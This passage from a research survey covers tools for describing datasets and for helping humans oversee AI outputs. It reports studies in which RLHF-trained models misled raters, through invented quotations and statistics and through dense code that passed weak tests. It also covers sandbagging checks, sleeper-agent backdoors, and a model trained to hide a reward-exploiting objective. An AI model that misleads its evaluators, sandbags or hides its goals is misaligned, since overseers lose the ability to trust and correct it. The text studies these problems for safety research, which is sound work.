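where δ measures how badly the description matches the feature. Suppose headlines with an active feature are clicked 30 percentage points more often than the rest. If 90% of the headlines that fit the description have the feature, 90% of those with the feature fit the description, and both are rare, then δ is slightly above 0.1 and the description still predicts a gap of at least 19 points. If the match is only 60%, δ is above 0.4 and the formula guarantees nothing.

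On three real datasets, 45 of the 60 hypotheses from HypotheSAEs were statistically significant, compared with at most 24 for any of three other methods. HypotheSAEs was also more than ten times faster and cheaper than recent methods that rely on language models throughout. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are powerful for finding concepts nobody thought to look for, though they may be less effective for acting on concepts researchers already know, such as steering a model away from one.

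More recent studies use these methods to examine what AI systems write. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds readable signs that AI wrote a text, and reports that these signs make strong classifiers. Jiang and colleagues compared chatbots and found that Grok-4 politely offered further help and asked users for more context, each 46 percentage points more often than GPT-5.

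Differences can also be shown through examples or graphs instead of described in words. *What is different between these datasets?* (Babbar, Guo and Rudin, 2024) mostly explains differences by showing typical or influential examples, which also works for data such as heart signals. *Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026) draws a model's answers to the same prompt as overlapping paths through a graph. In its user studies, the graph helped people judge which of two sets of answers was more varied, but people found specific differences more accurately by reading a plain list. A summary may therefore work best with the original texts beside it.

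### Predicting what a model will learn

Most of these methods check a description against the data it describes. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) also checked whether descriptions of training data predict how a model behaves after training on it. They studied preference data, in which each prompt has two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Training on this data makes a model more likely to give answers that resemble the chosen ones, including in ways nobody intended.

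Their method uses a sparse autoencoder to find groups of features that are more common in the chosen answers than in the rejected ones. It then looks for parts of the dataset where this gap is unusually large. Like validity in D5, the measure is a difference between two averages:

Δ = average gap inside one part of the data − average gap in the rest

Subtracting the rest matters because chosen answers may be longer, for example, which would make many features look more common in them everywhere.

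Bhalla and colleagues applied this to Dolci, a widely used open dataset, and trained Llama 3.1 8B on it. Across groups of features, the predictions explained about 90% of the variation in how much the model's answers changed (R² = 0.9). Predictions about particular kinds of prompt were less accurate (R² = 0.58), partly because many of those kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data. The prompts for this test came from Dolci, so it provides little evidence about how the model behaves on unfamiliar prompts.

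The method also revealed that some of the chosen answers in Dolci comply with unsafe requests. After training, the model did worse on a safety test and more readily answered questions it had previously refused. Someone who inspected the data this way before training could remove such examples, or change the training so that the model does not learn from them.

### Steinhardt's oversight assistants

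Jacob Steinhardt, one of Zhong's PhD advisers, now wants to build AI assistants that answer questions about other AI models. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) sets out the plan for Transluce, an organisation that develops tools for understanding AI systems. One of his example questions is when a model *sandbags*, or deliberately does worse than it can. The assistant would turn the question into a testable criterion, find cases that meet it, and give people the code to check them.

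For sandbagging, the criterion is a short program. It takes a task description, such as "moderately difficult coding problems", and has a language model write 20 tasks that fit. The model under study does each task twice, once with the label "[SAFETY EVAL]" and once without. A third model rates the skill of every answer from 0 to 10. If the average is more than 1.5 points lower with the label, the program counts this as sandbagging. The assistant then looks for task descriptions that meet this criterion.

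Like D5, the search looks for a description in words and tests it by comparing two averages. But this use of the idea for oversight is Steinhardt's own, and his introduction to the plan does not mention Zhong or their joint papers on describing data.

Steinhardt wants to train the assistant on the results of a great many such programs. He writes that this training data "can never be 'wrong'", because running a program shows what its output is. That is true, but in the sandbagging example the output depends on a language model's ratings. If that model overrates confident answers, the program will still run correctly and the assistant will learn the mistake. The label may also fail to reveal a model that recognises tests in some other way. People can rerun the program and read the answers themselves, but to notice a rating mistake they must be able to tell a skilled answer from a poor one.

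## Helping people check AI answers, and what happens when they cannot

Zhong's lecture example of non-programmers picking out the correct database query comes from his own research. Zhong, Snell and colleagues built a system for this called APEL, which they describe in *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (2022).

### Choosing a query without reading it

Reading the queries is hard even for programmers. Suppose someone wants the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. One plausible query lists the first names of cat owners and those of dog owners, then returns the names on both lists. If Alice Smith owns a cat and Alice Jones owns a dog, the query returns "Alice", though neither student has both pets. Someone who knows no SQL can see the mistake by looking at those two students.

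APEL creates such cases automatically. Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, generates many queries for a question. The system groups the ones that behave alike and keeps the 16 most frequent groups, taking their frequencies as starting probabilities. It then runs these candidates on a tiny database and shows the person the question, the database and the different results. The person picks the right result, and the system updates each candidate:

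new probability ∝ old probability × chance of the person's choice if this query were correct

Because people make mistakes, a candidate that does not match a person's choice becomes less likely but stays on the list. Each person answers up to three such questions per query.

The database has to be small, so that people can work out the answer, and it has to separate the candidates. In the lecture's example, the question is "How old is the youngest person from department A?" and three queries are equally likely. They return the youngest age in the whole company, the youngest in department A and the oldest in department A. If the database contains only Collin, 26, and Bob, 23, both from department A, the queries return 23, 23 and 26. The right answer is therefore 23 with probability 2/3 and 26 with probability 1/3, and someone who always answers correctly provides

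−(2/3) log₂(2/3) − (1/3) log₂(1/3) ≈ 0.92 bits

of information. One bit is the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. Identifying one of three equally likely queries takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, so some doubt remains: the answer 23 leaves two candidates. Adding a 20-year-old from department B would make the results 20, 23 and 26, and a single answer would then settle the question.

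To find such databases, the system generates large random ones, much as in Zhong's 2020 work on test suites. It keeps the most informative, then deletes rows while trying to preserve the information. The databases in the study had about eight rows on average.

Eleven university students with no computer science degree and no SQL experience watched a 12-minute video and then labelled 240 questions from Spider, a standard text-to-SQL dataset. The table shows the percentage of correct queries at each of Spider's difficulty levels.

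| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extra hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex's most likely query | 78 | 65 | 43 | 36 | 59 |
| Students using APEL | 83 | 80 | 73 | 47 | 75 |
| Spider's original expert labels | 93 | 78 | 63 | 50 | 75 |
| Correct query among the candidates | 91 | 91 | 92 | 69 | 88 |

The students working with the AI did better than the AI alone, which is the harder half of the sandwiching test. The study did not measure how well they did without the AI, but people who know no SQL could hardly have written the queries themselves.

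The finding that the students matched the experts depends on how the researchers established the correct answers. Two of the researchers worked through all 240 questions with APEL, settled their disagreements by discussion and compared the results with Spider's labels. They corrected 61 labels, kept the original wherever a question was ambiguous and wrote down a reason for each change. One faulty label was meant to count each singer's concerts but left out singers who had given none. Spider's corresponding author endorsed the corrections. This standard may favour the students a little, because the researchers used the same tool as the students, while the original experts had no AI-written candidates to choose from.

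APEL can't help when the correct query is missing from the candidates, which happened for 12% of the questions. Some questions were too vague to have one right answer, such as how many friends Kyle has when the database contains two Kyles. Some students found the work so boring that they would not want to do it again.

### Splitting programs so that people can repair them

A person who knows that a program gives the wrong result still has to find the bug. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, had GPT-4 rewrite its own faulty programs as smaller functions, each with a description of its job. Splitting a program badly can make it harder to debug, so the researchers needed a way to measure which splits help. They defined the *assistive value* of a split as

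∫₀ᵀ (share of tests the program passes after t minutes of human repair) dt

The score is the area under a curve of the share of tests passed over time, so faster and more complete repairs score higher. Suppose a program passes 40% of its tests until someone fixes it completely. Over 30 minutes, a fix after 10 minutes scores 0.4 × 10 + 1 × 20 = 24, and a fix after 20 minutes scores 18.

Wen and his coauthors recorded programmers repairing different splits of the same program and asked them what had helped or got in the way. They put these records into a language model's prompt as examples. The model then criticised a first attempt at splitting a new program, rewrote it and chose among the rewritten versions. It learned to put special cases into their own functions, break up nested loops and make the program's overall plan visible.

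The study took 177 hours and involved 19 non-experts and 11 experts, six of them medallists in national or international programming olympiads. They worked on 30 problems that GPT-4 had failed to solve. Without help, non-experts fully repaired 30.0% of the programs and experts repaired 56.7%. With the learned splits, non-experts repaired 63.3%, slightly more than experts without help, and experts repaired 90%. The paper's summary describes the non-experts' gain of 33.3 percentage points as "33.3% more problems", which understates it because their success rate more than doubled. The splits also cut the time non-experts took to reach an average of 68% of tests passed from 40 minutes to 12.

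When asked which of two splits would be more useful, people were right 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. GPT-3.5 was right 62.5% of the time after learning from the repair records. A developer would therefore have learned little by asking people which version they preferred. All 30 programs contained bugs, so the study measured how well people repair a faulty program, not whether they would notice the fault in one that looked correct.

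### Explanations that sound right

Another way to help people is to have a model explain its answers. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) judged explanations by their *counterfactual simulatability*, which is whether a person who reads an explanation can predict how the model will answer related questions. If a model answers that eagles can fly because "all birds can fly", a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it does, the explanation has helped the reader predict the model's answer correctly, even though the claim about birds is false.

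The main measure is *precision*, the share of related questions on which the model gives the answer its explanation implies, counting only questions where the explanation implies one. For example, GPT-4 said it is hard to get a BLT, a sandwich with bacon, in Casablanca because people in Morocco do not commonly eat pork, yet it answered no when asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there. The explanation was sensible and factually correct, but it misled readers about how GPT-4 would answer the second question.

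On yes/no questions of fact, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81% to 84%, compared with about 77% for GPT-3.5's. Having the model reason before it answered gave no clear advantage over having it explain afterwards. People's ratings of how plausible each explanation was had almost no correlation with precision (0.012, where 1 would be a perfect match). Different people's ratings correlated at 0.388, so disagreement between raters does not explain the result. Training a model to give explanations that people like may therefore not help them predict its answers.

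Chen and colleagues had people make predictions only after reading an explanation, so the study can't show how much the explanations added to what people would have guessed anyway. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a two-phase design to test whether explanations improve people's predictions.

### Training that makes errors harder to catch

If Zhong's case for oversight is right, a model trained on ratings will learn to exploit its raters' mistakes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using 150 hours of work with human raters. Earlier researchers had studied misleading models by creating them deliberately, for example by telling a model to deceive people. Wen and his coauthors tested whether standard training would make a model mislead people without anyone intending it.

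The researchers used two tasks. In the first, a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, far too long to read in that time. In the second task, a model of similar size wrote programs for difficult coding problems. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. For both tasks, the researchers knew the correct answers and paid raters more for correct judgments.

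For question answering, the researchers tried two reward models, which score answers in place of human raters during RLHF. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This imitated how the students checked programs, since in a pilot study they wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward matched individual students' judgements almost as closely as the students' judgements matched each other.

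Human raters then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which.

| Training score | Change in approval (percentage points) | Raters' errors, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, specific | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Question answering, general | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

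Approval rose in all three cases, but the share of correct answers barely changed. With the specific reward model, raters were wrong more often than chance. They had not become careless, since they used the full three minutes on the passages both before and after the models were trained, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, the models were correct more often and misled raters far less often.

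The raters' comments help explain what had changed. The original question-answering model sometimes invented irrelevant evidence or argued for both answers at once. After training, it made up more convincing quotations and statistics, picked out passages that seemed to support its answer, and argued for only that answer. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer separate functions, so students had to rely on their own tests, all of which its faulty programs could pass. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but failed the first test a student tried.

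Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the faulty programs with a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Probes had scored 99.3%, where 50% is chance, on a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared in the prompt. On the model trained with RLHF, the probe did little better than chance. One possible reason is that the sleeper agent switches into a distinct mode when it writes bad code, while the RLHF model may have no internal sign that its program is wrong. A detector that works on deliberately built examples may therefore miss faulty code that a model has learned to write unintentionally.

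### A dispute over the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on the experiment. In its code, they found that the question-answering model was given only the opening of each passage during training, less than 500 tokens. They had GPT-4o compare the shortened passages with the originals, and it rated 86–88% of them as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passage at all. Because the model usually couldn't work out the right answer and the reward models couldn't recognise it, the best strategy left was to guess and argue well. When they ran the original code themselves, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

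The critics then repeated the training with the general reward model, giving both models the full passage. They also switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, but in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the failure to learn the task. They did not determine whether the newer model or the new prompts had stopped accuracy from falling.

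Chandna and colleagues' evidence also has gaps, because they did not repeat the human study and retrained only one of the three versions. The cuts were milder in programming, where about a third of the problem descriptions were too long and lost their endings. The model could also write at most 384 tokens, and they suggest that this limit may have encouraged the dense code that confused the students.

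The original authors replied that the reward models' flaws were part of the design, because real raters also work with limited information. Wen added that the human judges in an earlier study had not seen the whole story either. The critics answered that those judges had other help, and that the paper never mentions these choices. An appendix lists what the reward models received, without the passage, but the text doesn't discuss the omission.

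The reply is more convincing for the reward models than for the model in training, because hurried raters are common but few developers would knowingly train a model to answer questions about text it cannot see. The human results still show that people with a few minutes to check an answer accept more wrong ones from a model that has learned to persuade a weak judge, but they are poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in commercial systems that optimise for user feedback.

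Other researchers have tested whether people can detect such a problem. In 2025, Anthropic had four teams investigate a model it had trained to exploit the biases of reward models and hide that it was doing so. The three teams with access to the training data uncovered the hidden objective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a similar model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025) so that others could try their own methods. Like the sleeper agent, both models were built to misbehave, so methods that work on them may not detect habits that a model picks up by accident.

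Jiaxin Wen, who led the work on decomposition and on RLHF, has since tried to do without human raters. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), which Zhong did not co-author, Wen, Ankner and colleagues trained models on labels the models had generated themselves. On tests of truthfulness and mathematics, this worked as well as training on the correct labels. The method did no better than chance when the better poem was defined as the one that mentioned the sun, a preference the model had no way of knowing.
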